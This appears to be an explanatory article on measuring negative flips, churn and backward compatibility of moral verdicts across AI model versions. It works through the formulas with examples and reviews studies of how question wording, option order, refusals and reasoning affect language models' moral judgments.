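# Negative flip rates and backward compatibility for moral verdicts across AI model versions

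## How a better model can reverse answers that were right before

A new version of an AI model can score higher on average than its predecessor and still fail on cases the predecessor got right. Machine learning researchers call each such case a negative flip, and the share of test cases that are negative flips is the negative flip rate. They call an update backward compatible, a term from software engineering, if it produces few or no negative flips. Most research on the subject covers tasks that have an answer key, such as labelling photographs or solving arithmetic problems. But people also ask language models moral questions, and the answers to these can also reverse from one version to the next.

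### Updates, classifiers and verdicts

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. A model update replaces the old model with a new one, and the two may differ in almost any aspect of their training. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), a study of language-model updates, says common reasons for the differences include more or better data, a new architecture (the design of the network), an improved training method, a larger vocabulary and longer training. Meta's Llama 2, for instance, was trained on more data than Llama 1 and could take in longer texts.

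A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. An image classifier takes a photograph, computes a probability for each category on its list, and outputs the most probable one. To score it, a tester needs a reference answer for each photograph, called the label or the ground truth. Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the output matches the reference answer.

Language models write text, so using one as a classifier requires restricting its replies. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, did this with 500 everyday situations. They told the model to answer only "It's good," "It's wrong" or "It's acceptable." They gave each option a random letter and computed each letter's probability from the model's output scores, instead of using a written reply. The most probable option can serve as the model's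 verdict. For another set of cases, with two possible actions labelled A and B, they ran every case in both orders and averaged the results, which was sensible because language models sometimes favour an option for its position alone.

The other way to get a verdict is to have the model write an answer and take the verdict from the text. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) sent 100 moral scenarios to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked each to fill in a structured form with a yes-or-no judgment, a confidence rating and a few sentences of reasoning. Madur excluded 37 of the 3,000 requests because they failed or returned output that the software could not read.

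Testers must also decide how to handle refusals. For the two-action cases, Shaw and colleagues forbade the model to begin its answer with "I cannot." Without such a rule, the model will sometimes refuse, and the tester must either discard the case or count the refusal as a separate verdict. The choice matters when a model is updated, because the new version may decline to answer where the old one gave an opinion.

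### Four things that can happen to a case

Suppose a woman has promised to meet a friend for lunch. On her way, she finds a stranger who has fallen off a bicycle and is bleeding. She stays until the ambulance comes and misses the lunch. A tester asks the old model and the new one whether breaking the promise was acceptable or wrong. The reference answer is "acceptable." Each model can be right or wrong, so there are four possible results.

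| Old model's verdict | New model's verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| acceptable | acceptable | both right |
| wrong | wrong | both wrong |
| acceptable | wrong | negative flip |
| wrong | acceptable | positive flip |

The terms for the last two rows come from *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), a study of image classifiers. In the negative flip, the old model's answer tells a person that she did nothing wrong, while the new model's answer to the same question reproaches her. In the positive flip, the old model's answer contains the reproach and the new model's answer drops it.

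When there are more than two possible verdicts, both models can be wrong in different ways. The old model might condemn the woman and the new one refuse to judge her. Neither verdict matches the reference answer, so the change is neither a negative nor a positive flip, although anyone who asked both models would notice it. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that such changes should be counted, since users may have learned to cope with a familiar mistake.

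### Why the average hides flips

The change in accuracy equals positive flips minus negative flips, divided by the number of cases. In a test of 1,000 cases, a new model with 20 positive flips and no negative flips gains two percentage points, and so does one with 220 positive flips and 200 negative flips. Readers can't tell these two updates apart from the accuracy gain alone.

Real updates can look much like the second case. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared small versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, two generations of Alibaba's language model, on 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points, or about 60 questions. The old model had answered 1,245 questions correctly, and the new model got 365 of those (29%) wrong. The new model must therefore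 have correctly answered about 430 questions that the old one had missed, which means nearly 800 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

The same pair of models behaved very differently on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. Accuracy rose by 3.1 points, and the new model got wrong only 31 of the 1,196 problems the old model had answered correctly. The test format probably explains part of the difference. On MMLU-Pro, Sheng and Lu read the answer directly from the scores of the options, without letting the model reason first, and the old model had low confidence on most of the questions that flipped. On GSM8K, the model wrote out its working. A one-word moral verdict is closer to the MMLU-Pro format, which is some reason to expect flips in moral tests but is not evidence of how many.

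Some of these reversals are noise, since a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. They do not all go away when a tester allows for that. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, put 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions to each model ten times and counted a question as changed only if the shift exceeded what imprecise measurement would produce. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 accuracy rose by 1.6 points, while 11.0% of the questions reliably improved and 10.3% reliably got worse. (Sheng and Lu, with another selection of questions and a single answer to each, found that this same update lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. Even the sign of so small a gain can depend on the test.)

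The losses were also uneven across subjects. Cacioli found that Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics, so a physics student who upgraded because the average had risen would have done worse. The overall score on a moral test could hide a similar split, since it may well rise when a new model improves on cases about physical harm but gets worse on cases about promises.

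A better model can make new mistakes because ordinary training minimises the average error over the training examples without taking the old model's answers into account. Yan and colleagues point out that many settings of a network's parameters reach the same average error while failing on different examples. They compared two copies of an image classifier that had the same design and training data but were trained from different random starting points. Both reached 78.3% accuracy, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences go each way, swapping one copy for the other produces a negative flip on 5.2% of all images without improving accuracy.

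Simple models also have this problem. In *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) retrained logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, on unchanged credit-risk data. On average, the second model kept 94.5% of the first one's right answers. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) reports that changing only the random starting point of models that analyse sentence structure produced negative flips in at least 1.55% of cases.

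A lower error rate therefore does not guarantee fewer flips. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) replaced BERT, a language model Google published in 2018, with a larger version on the task of deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Accuracy rose by 0.35 percentage points, but the negative flip rate was 2.82%, about eight times the gain.

### Regressions

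Software engineers use the word "regression" for this kind of loss, where something that worked before an update fails after it. This sense is unrelated to statistical regression, and both Yan and colleagues and Xie and colleagues add a footnote to say which one they mean. Programmers guard against regressions by rerunning their old checks after every change. Xie and colleagues explain that this habit transfers badly to neural networks because a network does not divide into separate functions that an engineer can test one at a time, as an ordinary program does. The remaining option is to collect cases with reference answers, run both versions on them and count the negative flips.

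A regression can do more damage than an old error of the same size, because people and other programs have adapted to the old model. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor whose system predicts which patients will have to return to hospital, with 95% accuracy. After a year, she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a 98% accurate replacement that makes errors on elderly patients. Unaware of this, she keeps trusting it and may make the wrong decision for some of them.

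Srivastava and colleagues describe a case in which software has adapted to an earlier model. A finance department scans receipts with a text-recognition model and checks the company names against a list of known fakes, including "G00gle llc.", which has zeros in place of the letter o. An updated model reads more text correctly overall but tends to mistake zeros for letters. It reads the fake name as the real one, so the receipt is accepted.

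Bansal and colleagues introduced backward compatibility to machine learning in 2019, as a problem of teamwork between people and AI. In 2020, Srivastava and colleagues measured it in retraining experiments on tables, images and text. Yan and colleagues introduced the negative flip to image classification in a paper they released in late 2020 and presented in 2021. Xie and colleagues extended the measurement to language tasks in 2021, and Echterhoff and colleagues extended it to summaries and other free text in 2024. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) deals with image classifiers that have to learn new categories. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (November 2026) applies the negative flip rate to a model that learns to decline unanswerable questions, and that may also start declining questions it used to answer correctly.

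### When the answer key is a moral one

Calling an earlier answer right requires a reference answer. Assuming one exists is modest for photographs and arithmetic, but for moral cases the reference answers come from people's judgments, and someone has to choose the people. The everyday situations that Shaw and colleagues used come from Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgments that *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) assembled to train a system called Delphi. Crowdworkers, who are paid online for small tasks, made these judgments for earlier datasets, and Norm Bank reused them unchanged.

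The two-action cases in the same study come from MoralChoice, a dataset whose annotators marked which of ten moral rules each action violates. The rules, such as "Do not break your promises", come from the philosopher Bernard Gert. In 687 of the cases, one action is clearly preferable. In the other 680, both actions break some rule. For those cases, Shaw and colleagues reported only how much a model's answers changed, because they could not call a change better or worse without a clearly moral option. Madur used no reference answers and measured only whether models agreed with one another and with themselves.

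Whether it is acceptable to break a promise is clearer in some cases than in others. 1000-Word Philosophy's *W.D. Ross’s Ethics of “Prima Facie” Duties* (2023) introduces Ross's view that a duty such as promise-keeping can give way to a weightier one, and compares two cases. In both, someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch gets a call from their mother. In the first, she has had an accident and needs to get to hospital, and breaking the promise seems obviously fine. In the second, her car has broken down and she wants a lift to the food bank where she volunteers, and the essay describes this case as less clear.

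Suppose that an old model calls the broken promise in the food-bank case acceptable and its successor calls it wrong. The change is a negative flip if the tester's answer key lists "acceptable" and a positive flip if it lists "wrong". This raises the question of whether measures that presuppose a correct answer are still meaningful when informed people disagree about what that answer is.

Developers can reduce negative flips during training by penalising a new model whenever it departs from answers where the old model matched the answer key. But a developer may come to think that the old model excused broken promises too easily, and may want a stricter successor. If the key still lists the lenient verdicts as correct, the training penalises the change the developer wants. Whether and how much this penalty holds back such a change depends on how the training works and who revises the key.

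## What each compatibility measure counts

All the common compatibility measures come from the same four counts. Suppose a tester puts 1,000 moral cases to an old model and a new one. Each case has two possible verdicts, "wrong" and "acceptable", and a reference answer that, for now, nobody disputes. These are the results:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 760 | 40 (negative flips) |
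| **Old model wrong** | 90 (positive flips) | 110 |

The old model is right on 800 cases (80%) and the new model on 850 (85%). Each measure counts some of these cases and divides by a total, but the totals differ.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Negative flip rate (NFR) | negative flips / all cases | 40 / 1,000 = 4% |
| Positive flip rate (PFR) | positive flips / all cases | 90 / 1,000 = 9% |
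| Churn | cases with different verdicts / all cases | 130 / 1,000 = 13% |
| Backward trust compatibility (BTC) | both right / old model right | 760 / 800 = 95% |
| Backward error compatibility (BEC) | both wrong / new model wrong | 110 / 150 = 73.3% |
| Relative NFR | NFR / ((1 − old error) × new error) | 0.04 / (0.80 × 0.15) = 33.3% |

### Flip rates and the change in accuracy

The change in accuracy depends only on the flips, because the 760 cases that both models got right cancel out:

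new accuracy − old accuracy = (760 + 90) / 1,000 − (760 + 40) / 1,000 = PFR − NFR

Here the gain is 9% − 4%, or five percentage points. The identity holds for any number of possible verdicts, because a case that both models get wrong adds nothing to either model's accuracy.

NFR measures the losses behind the net gain, in which the new model lost four cases for every nine it won. It does not show how many cases the old model had right. Echterhoff and colleagues measured several updates on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K. The NFR was 2.0% from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, two small Microsoft models, and 8.5% from Llama 1 to Llama 2. Despite its lower NFR, the Phi update lost a larger share of the old model's correct answers. Phi 1 had solved only 3.4% of the problems, and Phi 1.5 failed 59% of those, while Llama 2 failed about 35% of the problems Llama 1 had solved.

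An NFR of zero can be a bad sign. Xie and colleagues tested whether models could detect that swapping "more" for "less" changes the meaning of a sentence. The old model failed on every pair, so there were no correct answers for the new model to reverse, and the NFR was 0%.

Dividing by the old model's correct answers avoids this problem. Sheng and Lu divide this way but still call the result the negative flip rate. They report 29.3% for the Qwen update on MMLU-Pro, while the formula in the table above would give 12.2% for the same 365 flips. In the moral test, the two formulas give 5% and 4%. The gap is small because the old model was right on most cases, but it can be large on a hard test. Anyone comparing published rates therefore needs to check the denominator.

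### Churn

Churn is the only one of the six measures that needs no reference answers, because the tester only compares the two verdicts on each case. But it doesn't separate corrections from losses, so the 13% figure combines 90 corrections and 40 losses.

Accuracy gives only loose limits on churn. Two models can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so churn cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, as *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves. Churn also cannot be smaller than the difference in their accuracy. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of two classifiers with 90% and 91% accuracy, whose churn could be anything from 1% to 19%. For the two moral models, the limits are 5% and 35%.

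With only two possible verdicts, every change is either a positive or a negative flip, so churn equals PFR plus NFR. Combined with the accuracy identity, this gives

NFR = (churn − accuracy gain) / 2 = (13% − 5%) / 2 = 4%

A reader can therefore calculate the NFR of a yes-or-no test from accuracy and churn alone. With three or more possible verdicts, the same formula gives an upper limit, because churn then also includes changes from one wrong answer to another.

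*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for managing deployed language-model systems, applies the churn formula to whether a system answers a request, declines it, passes it to a person or authorises an action. It treats a change as a reason to inspect the request, not as a failure in itself. The paper also points out a limitation that matters for moral cases. If a model changes its answer from "acceptable" to "wrong", it has answered both times, so this version of churn does not register the reversal. To catch both kinds of change, a tester has to record the verdict as well as whether the model gave one.

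### Answers kept and errors inherited

BTC and BEC describe the same 40 negative flips from two sides. BTC compares them with the old model's 800 right answers, of which the new model kept 95%. BEC compares them with the new model's 150 errors, of which 73.3% are errors the old model also made. This gives two more routes to the NFR:

NFR = old accuracy × (1 − BTC) = 0.80 × 0.05 = 4%

NFR = new error × (1 − BEC) = 0.15 × 0.267 = 4%

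Srivastava and colleagues, who proposed BEC, describe BTC as the percentage of trust preserved after an update. But BTC is the percentage of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right. It doesn't measure whether people's trust depends on those answers.

They recommend reporting both scores because BTC is almost certain to be high when the new model makes few errors. Suppose that on another 1,000 cases the old model gets 950 right and the new one 980, and that 16 of the new model's 20 errors are on cases the old model had right. BEC is 4 / 20, or 20%, so four out of five remaining errors are new. BTC is 934 / 950, or 98.3%, and would still be 97.9% if all 20 errors were new, so a high BTC doesn't show how many of them are.

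*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* reports the complement of BEC as "negative flip impact", the share of the new model's errors that occur on cases the old model got right. In the main example, it is 40 of 150 errors, or 26.7%.

However, BEC can fall when a model improves. Suppose the new moral model also corrects 50 of the 110 cases that both models got wrong, and nothing else changes. Accuracy rises from 85% to 90%, while NFR and BTC stay the same. But the new model now makes 100 errors, 60 of which the old model also made, so BEC drops from 73.3% to 60%. A developer who aimed only for a high BEC would have a reason to leave old mistakes in place. An exact copy of the old model would score 100% on both BTC and BEC without correcting any mistakes.

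### Flips compared with chance

NFR cannot exceed the new model's error rate, so it tends to be higher on harder tests. Yan and colleagues introduced relative NFR to allow for this. It divides the number of negative flips by the number expected if the two models' errors were independent. The new moral model is wrong on 15% of all cases. With independent errors, it would also be wrong on 15% of the 800 cases the old model got right, which is 120. It was wrong on 40 of them, so relative NFR is 40/120, or 33.3%.

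In the paper that introduced the correction, a small image classifier, ResNet-18, was trained twice on each of two collections of photographs. NFR was 6.4% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, and 7.8% on iNaturalist, which covers plant and animal species. After the correction, the relative rates were 30.5% and 31.9%, so most of the gap in NFR came from iNaturalist being harder.

Relative NFR can fall below 100% even when no one tried to make the new model compatible. The two ResNet-18 copies had no compatibility training and still produced under a third of the flips expected by chance. Yan and colleagues attribute the overlap in errors to the shared training data. Some moral cases may likewise be hard for any model, and shared errors on those cases would also lower relative NFR.

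Like BEC, relative NFR can get worse when the new model corrects more old errors. In the variant with 50 more corrections, it rises from 33.3% to 50%, although the update is better in every respect. Both measures should be reported with accuracy and plain NFR.

### How many flips retraining causes by itself

To judge whether an NFR of 4% is high, a tester needs to know how many flips would occur without any substantive change to the model. Retraining the model on the same data gives such a baseline.

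| Retrained model | Task | Accuracy | NFR | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Labelling photographs | 78.3% | about 5.2% | Yan and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 | Labelling photographs | 69.7% | 6.4% | Yan and colleagues |
| BERT | Six language tasks | 84–92% | about 2–4% | Xie and colleagues |
| BERT | Judging whether one text implies another, with little training data | 63% | 11.4% | Xie and colleagues |
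| Logistic regression | Predicting credit risk | 70.5% | 3.9% or 6.4% | Srivastava and colleagues |

The ResNet-152 NFR of 5.2% is half of the 10.4% of images on which the two copies differ. Yan and colleagues assume this even split, but it follows from the accuracy identity, because positive and negative flips must be equal in number if accuracy does not change. It is unclear whether the 10.4% includes images that both copies mislabel in different ways, which can easily happen with 1,000 categories. If it does, the true NFR is below 5.2%.

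The credit-risk row has two values because the published scores are inconsistent. Srivastava and colleagues report an average BTC of 94.5% and an average BEC of 78.3% over 25 pairs of models. Both scores depend on the same negative flips, so they should give the same NFR. At 70.5% accuracy, however, the BTC gives 0.705 × 0.055, or 3.9%, and the BEC gives 0.295 × 0.217, or 6.4%. If the BTC is right, the BEC should be about 87%. The gap looks too large to come from averaging over pairs, so one of the figures is probably wrong.

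Srivastava and colleagues also pooled the flips from many pairs of models to see whether the same people's records kept flipping. All the flips seemed to fall within about 800 of the 1,973 test records, but two pairs might share no flipped records. A single comparison therefore finds only some of the unstable cases.

The baseline also varies in size. Xie and colleagues trained 20 old and 20 new copies of BERT to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and compared all 400 old-new pairs. The average NFR was 4.3%, with a spread of 1.5 points either way. When the new copies were of a larger BERT, the average was 5.4%, with a spread of 2.7 points. Retraining alone would therefore account for most of the flips in that upgrade.

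The same could be true of the 40 negative flips in the moral test. If retraining the old model would have produced about as many, the 40 flips are not evidence that the developer's new data or methods changed the model's verdicts. The baselines in the table cannot show whether it would have, because they come from small models trained for a single task. Few testers could afford to retrain a large language model for the comparison. They can ask one model the same question repeatedly, but that measures only variation within one version.

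### When both models are wrong in different ways

When a test allows three or more verdicts, one incorrect answer can replace another, and neither flip rate counts the change. Suppose a nurse reports a colleague for giving a patient the wrong dose. The tester asks whether reporting the colleague was wrong, permissible or required, and the reference answer is "required". The old model answers "permissible" and the new one answers "wrong".

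Echterhoff and colleagues propose an extended count for such cases. It includes every case on which the new model is wrong and its answer differs from the old model's:

extended NFR = cases where the new verdict is wrong and differs from the old one / all cases

For the nurse's case, the measures compare as follows.

| Old verdict | New verdict | NFR | Extended NFR | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
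| required | permissible | counted | counted | counted |
| permissible | wrong | not counted | counted | counted |
| permissible | permissible | not counted | not counted | not counted |
| permissible | required | not counted | not counted | counted |

The extended count differs from NFR only in the second row, where one wrong answer replaces another. This cannot happen when there are only two possible verdicts, so the two measures are then the same. The extended count equals churn minus positive flips.

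Suppose the 1,000 cases had allowed three verdicts and produced the same four counts, and that the two models gave different wrong verdicts in 30 of the 110 cases both got wrong. NFR would stay at 4%, the extended rate would be 7%, and churn would rise from 13% to 16%. BEC would stay at 73.3% because it counts those 30 cases as inherited errors even though the verdicts changed.

Researchers disagree about whether changes from one wrong answer to another matter. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) calls them benign and leaves them out. That is reasonable for a classifier that mistakes a photograph of a wolf for a husky and then for a coyote. But moral verdicts have an order, and a change from "permissible" to "wrong" moves the nurse's case further from "required". The opposite change would move it closer, but the extended count would record that as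 a loss too, so a tester still has to check the direction of each change.

Echterhoff and colleagues note that when a question has several correct answers, a model can also switch between them without producing a positive or negative flip.

### Graded scores for written answers

People who ask a language model for moral advice usually get a few paragraphs, and reducing these to one word discards most of the content. Echterhoff and colleagues therefore also define flips for free text. The tester gives each answer a score for its similarity to a reference text, then subtracts the old model's score from the new model's. The graded NFR is the share of cases where the score fell, and the graded PFR is the share where it rose. Two further numbers give the average size of the falls and of the rises. Together they account for the change in the average score:

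change in average score = (graded PFR × average rise) − (graded NFR × average fall)

One study compared Llama 1 and Llama 2 on summaries of written conversations, using ROUGE-1, a score based on how many single words a summary shares with the reference. The average barely rose, from 32.1 to 32.3 out of 100, but 49% of Llama 2's summaries scored lower than Llama 1's.

That 49% is not comparable with an NFR of 4% on yes-or-no cases, because the graded rate counts any drop in score, however small. This makes it hard to interpret without the size of the drops. Suppose a judge gives marks out of ten to moral advice on four cases, and the new model scores 0.1 lower than the old one on three of them and 2.3 higher on the fourth. The graded NFR is 75%, although the average drop is only 0.1 and the average score has risen by 0.5.

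The choice of score matters even more for moral answers. If the reference text is "It was wrong to break the promise" and the model writes "It was not wrong to break the promise", ROUGE-1 would rate the answer very highly because it contains every word of the reference and only one extra, although the verdict is reversed. The method of Echterhoff and colleagues works with any similarity score, including ratings from another language model, and a moral test would need a score that depends on both the verdict and the reasons. Such a score could also detect changes in the reasons, which a count of verdicts misses. For example, the old and new models might both rate missing a lunch to help an injured cyclist as acceptable, while only the old model's answer gives the cyclist's injuries as the reason.

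### Losses concentrated in one type of case

An NFR of 4% could mean a few losses everywhere or a collapse in one area. Suppose the 1,000 moral cases fall into three types:

| Type of case | Cases | Old model right | New model right | Negative flips | Positive flips | BTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 600 | 480 | 536 | 4 | 60 | 99.2% |
| Lying | 300 | 240 | 264 | 4 | 28 | 98.3% |
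| Promises | 100 | 80 | 50 | 32 | 2 | 60.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 850 | 40 | 90 | 95.0% |

The totals are the same as before, but 32 of the 40 negative flips are now about promises. The new model gets wrong two in five of the promise cases its predecessor got right, and its accuracy on prom/ise cases is 50%, no better than chance. Promises make up only a tenth of the test, so gains on the other cases outweigh the loss.

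Srivastava and colleagues produced this kind of pattern in a text recognition experiment. They retrained a model on a larger set of character images, having deliberately mislabelled some characters that people confuse, such as the letter o and the digit 0. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89% to 10%. Three of the 62 characters accounted for 48% of the negative flips. One of the three was the capital Z, whose labels they had not changed, so checking only the characters known to have bad labels would have missed its flips.

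The results also depend on how a tester groups the cases. In another experiment, Srivastava and colleagues trained a model to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, after reversing many of the labels on reviews of comedies. At some levels of mislabelling, the new model improved on both positive and negative reviews but got worse on comedies. A moral test could likewise show gains both on cases whose reference answer is "wrong" and on cases whose reference answer is "acceptable", while the model got worse on promise cases of both kinds. No one can list every relevant grouping in advance, so it helps to read the flipped cases and look for what they have in common.

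The NFR can be extreme on a narrow group of test cases. Xie and colleagues wrote templates to test particular features of language, such as whether a model treats "Christian remembers Alyssa" and "Alyssa is remembered by Christian" as equivalent. After an upgrade from BERT to its larger version, the NFR on 500 such pairs was 90%. The same kind of upgrade gave 2.8% and 5.9% on two ordinary collections of sentence pairs. Sentences from one template are nearly identical, and models tended to pass or fail almost all of them together, so the 90% rate is closer to one lost skill than to 450 separate losses. Moral cases that differ only in the names of the people would have the same problem.

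### Weighting flips by severity

Breaking results down by type still treats every flip within a type as equal. A new model that wrongly reproaches someone for missing a lunch has made a smaller mistake than one that approves of leaving an injured person without help. A tester can give each case a weight for how much a wrong verdict would matter, and compute

weighted NFR = total weight of negative flips / total weight of all cases

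Suppose 50 of the 1,000 cases involve danger to someone's life and get a weight of 10, while the other 950 get a weight of 1. The total weight is 1,450. If two of the 40 negative flips are among the grave cases, the weighted NFR is 58 / 1,450, or 4.0%, the same as the plain rate. If 20 of the flips are among the grave cases, the weighted NFR is 220 / 1,450, or 15.2%. With a weight of 2 instead of 10, the 15.2% would fall to 5.7%, so the result depends heavily on the weight the tester chooses.

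Weights can also depend on the direction of a change. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021), which deals with replacing stored predictions after a model improves, uses a ratio that sets how heavily a negative flip counts against a positive one. With a ratio of 10, the method kept BTC and BEC close to 100% in tests on photographs. In the moral example, 90 positive flips outweigh 40 negative ones only if a negative flip counts less than 2.25 times as much as a positive one. A developer who thinks losing a right answer is three times as bad as failing to gain one should consider this update a step back, even though accuracy rose.

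Some harms may not belong on a common scale. Abbas and colleagues separate failures that have a defensible price, such as a refund issued in error, from failures that people can only rank, such as a severe clinical mistake. They limit how often the second kind may happen, and gains elsewhere cannot justify exceeding that limit. A moral test could allow at most one negative flip among the 50 life-threatening cases, whatever the overall NFR. Choosing the limit is as much a value judgment as choosing the weights. Abbas and colleagues argue that the company running a system should not make such choices alone, because looser limits make its product look better. They say it should at least publish the choices and its reasons for them.

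## Telling a changed verdict from a noisy one

A flip count treats each model as having one verdict per case. But a language model can give different verdicts on the same case when a tester rewords the question, and sometimes when the tester asks it again. If the old model happens to answer one way and the new model the other, the difference looks like a flip even if the update did not cause it.

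### How the form of the question affects the verdict

Someone who approves of an action should answer "yes" to "Do you approve?" and "no" to "Do you oppose?" In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google such pairs of questions about 20 established dilemmas, in which one course of action breaks a moral rule for the greater good. Some models tended to give the same answer to both questions, which leaves it unclear whether they approve of the action.

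Huang separates the model's stance from its bias by comparing how often the model endorses the action when that requires answering "yes" with how often it does so when that requires answering "no".

stance = P(endorses, by "yes") + P(endorses, by "no") − 1

bias = P(endorses, by "yes") − P(endorses, by "no")

Stance and bias both run from −1 to 1. Suppose a model endorses a lie 30% of the time when endorsing it means answering "yes" and 90% of the time when it means answering "no". Its stance is 0.2, slightly in favour of the lie, and its bias is −0.6. A tester who asked only "Do you approve?" would report that the model usually condemns the lie, while one who asked only "Do you oppose?" would report that the model usually endorses it.

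Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning switched off, had a bias of −0.91. Huang also swapped the order of "yes" and "no", and found that 0.70 of this was a bias towards the word "no" and 0.21 a bias towards whichever option came last. GPT-5.6-Luna passed the same check with a bias of only −0.08. But when Huang labelled the options A and B and balanced their order, this model still had a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed, tending to approve when asked if it approved and to oppose when asked if it opposed. In a yes/no question, this bias and a bias towards the word "no" can cancel out.

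An update that only removed a bias towards answering "no" would change verdicts on a yes/no test even if the model's stance stayed the same. This would mainly affect close cases, since Huang found that the two forms of the question gave matching results when a model leaned strongly one way.

Option order is easier to deal with, because a test can present each case in both orders. Shaw and colleagues did this with their two-action cases, as did *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026). A test that counts flips should do the same, since individual answers can change with the order even when the average does not. The precaution is not always necessary for average scores, which barely moved when *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian attitudes in models, reversed the options on its rating scales.

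How someone tells the story matters more. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask if they were in the wrong. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) decided whether to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or to give no verdict. The researchers then changed either the posts' text or the models' instructions.

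| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (three runs did not all agree) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| An added remark meant to sway the judgment | 10.8% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |
| The model explains before giving its verdict | 22.8% |
| The instructions move to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions, only the post | 55.0% |

(The system prompt is a separate message in which a developer tells the model how to behave.)

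The 8.3% in the first row is an average across models, which ranged from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 13.4% for DeepSeek V3. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that trivial edits change verdicts little more than this self-disagreement would. However, the two figures are not quite comparable, because the 8.3% is the share of posts on which any of three runs differed, while the 7.5% is the share on which one new answer differed from the majority of those runs. If a model chooses between only two verdicts on each post, an unchanged model would differ from the majority on at most 5.5% of posts. Trivial edits therefore probably have a small effect of their own. The effect is clearest in GPT-4.1, which changed 7.3% of its verdicts after such edits.

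One narrator had questioned a girlfriend's choice to drink tea, because caffeine gave her severe anxiety. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the researchers replaced the narrator's closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three models switched to blaming the narrator. A changed verdict can be reasonable if the remark is evidence about the narrator. Retelling the same events in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, and those changes are harder to defend.

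A tester comparing two versions can prevent flips caused by differences in wording by giving both models exactly the same text. But a flip that appears only when a case is told in the first person may be weak evidence of how the new model judges the same conduct when the case is told another way. The tester can check whether the flip persists by telling each case in several ways.

### Free text, refusals and reasoning

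Letting the model answer in its own words removes the bias toward "yes", "no" or a particular option letter, but a person or another model then has to identify the verdict in the text. This step worked well in Huang's study, where the prompt described two courses of action and asked for a decision. Two other models read the replies. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored, and never assigned opposite decisions to the same reply.

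It worked less well in the Reddit study, where the models received only the post. The models gave no verdict on 21% of the unaltered posts, and two people who sorted a sample of replies into the five verdicts agreed on only 66% of them. Agreement rose to 89% when they only had to say whether the reply blamed the narrator. The prompts probably explain the difference, since Huang's required a choice between two actions, while the models often answered the Reddit posts with sympathy and practical advice. Many people ask for moral advice without requiring a choice, so a test that requires one is easier to score but less like ordinary use.

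Longer answers can also conflict in ways that a single verdict does not capture. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) used software and human annotators to turn free-text answers from three small models into logical statements. Up to 78% of the comparisons between answers to reworded questions contained a contradiction. But some rewordings changed the moral emphasis, so some of the contradictions may come from reasonable answers to different questions.

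Refusals can be mistaken for moral positions. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, tested GPT-4o on the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. When asked "Should I pull the lever?", the model said yes 14% of the time and no 17%. The other 69% of replies were refusals or gave no clear answer. When asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, it said yes 99% of the time.

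Leaving out the unclear replies would raise the share of "yes" answers from 14% to 45%, because 14 of the 31 clear answers were "yes". An update that only made the model refuse less could therefore look like a change in its moral views.

Many current models can also write out reasoning before they answer, and a setting controls how much. Madur compared five models with reasoning on and off and found little overall difference in how much they agreed with one another. But on 21 disputed scenarios out of 100, the average number of model pairs that agreed, out of ten possible pairs, rose from 5.4 without reasoning to 6.7 with it. Madur also found that reasoning changed the ethical framework a model named for its answer more often than it changed the verdict.

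Reasoning does not remove the effects of question form. Huang found that the maximum reasoning setting in Claude Sonnet 4.6 cut the bias towards the last option from 0.13 to 0.02 but did not remove the effect of the answer word. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that four reasoning models still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the instructions changed.

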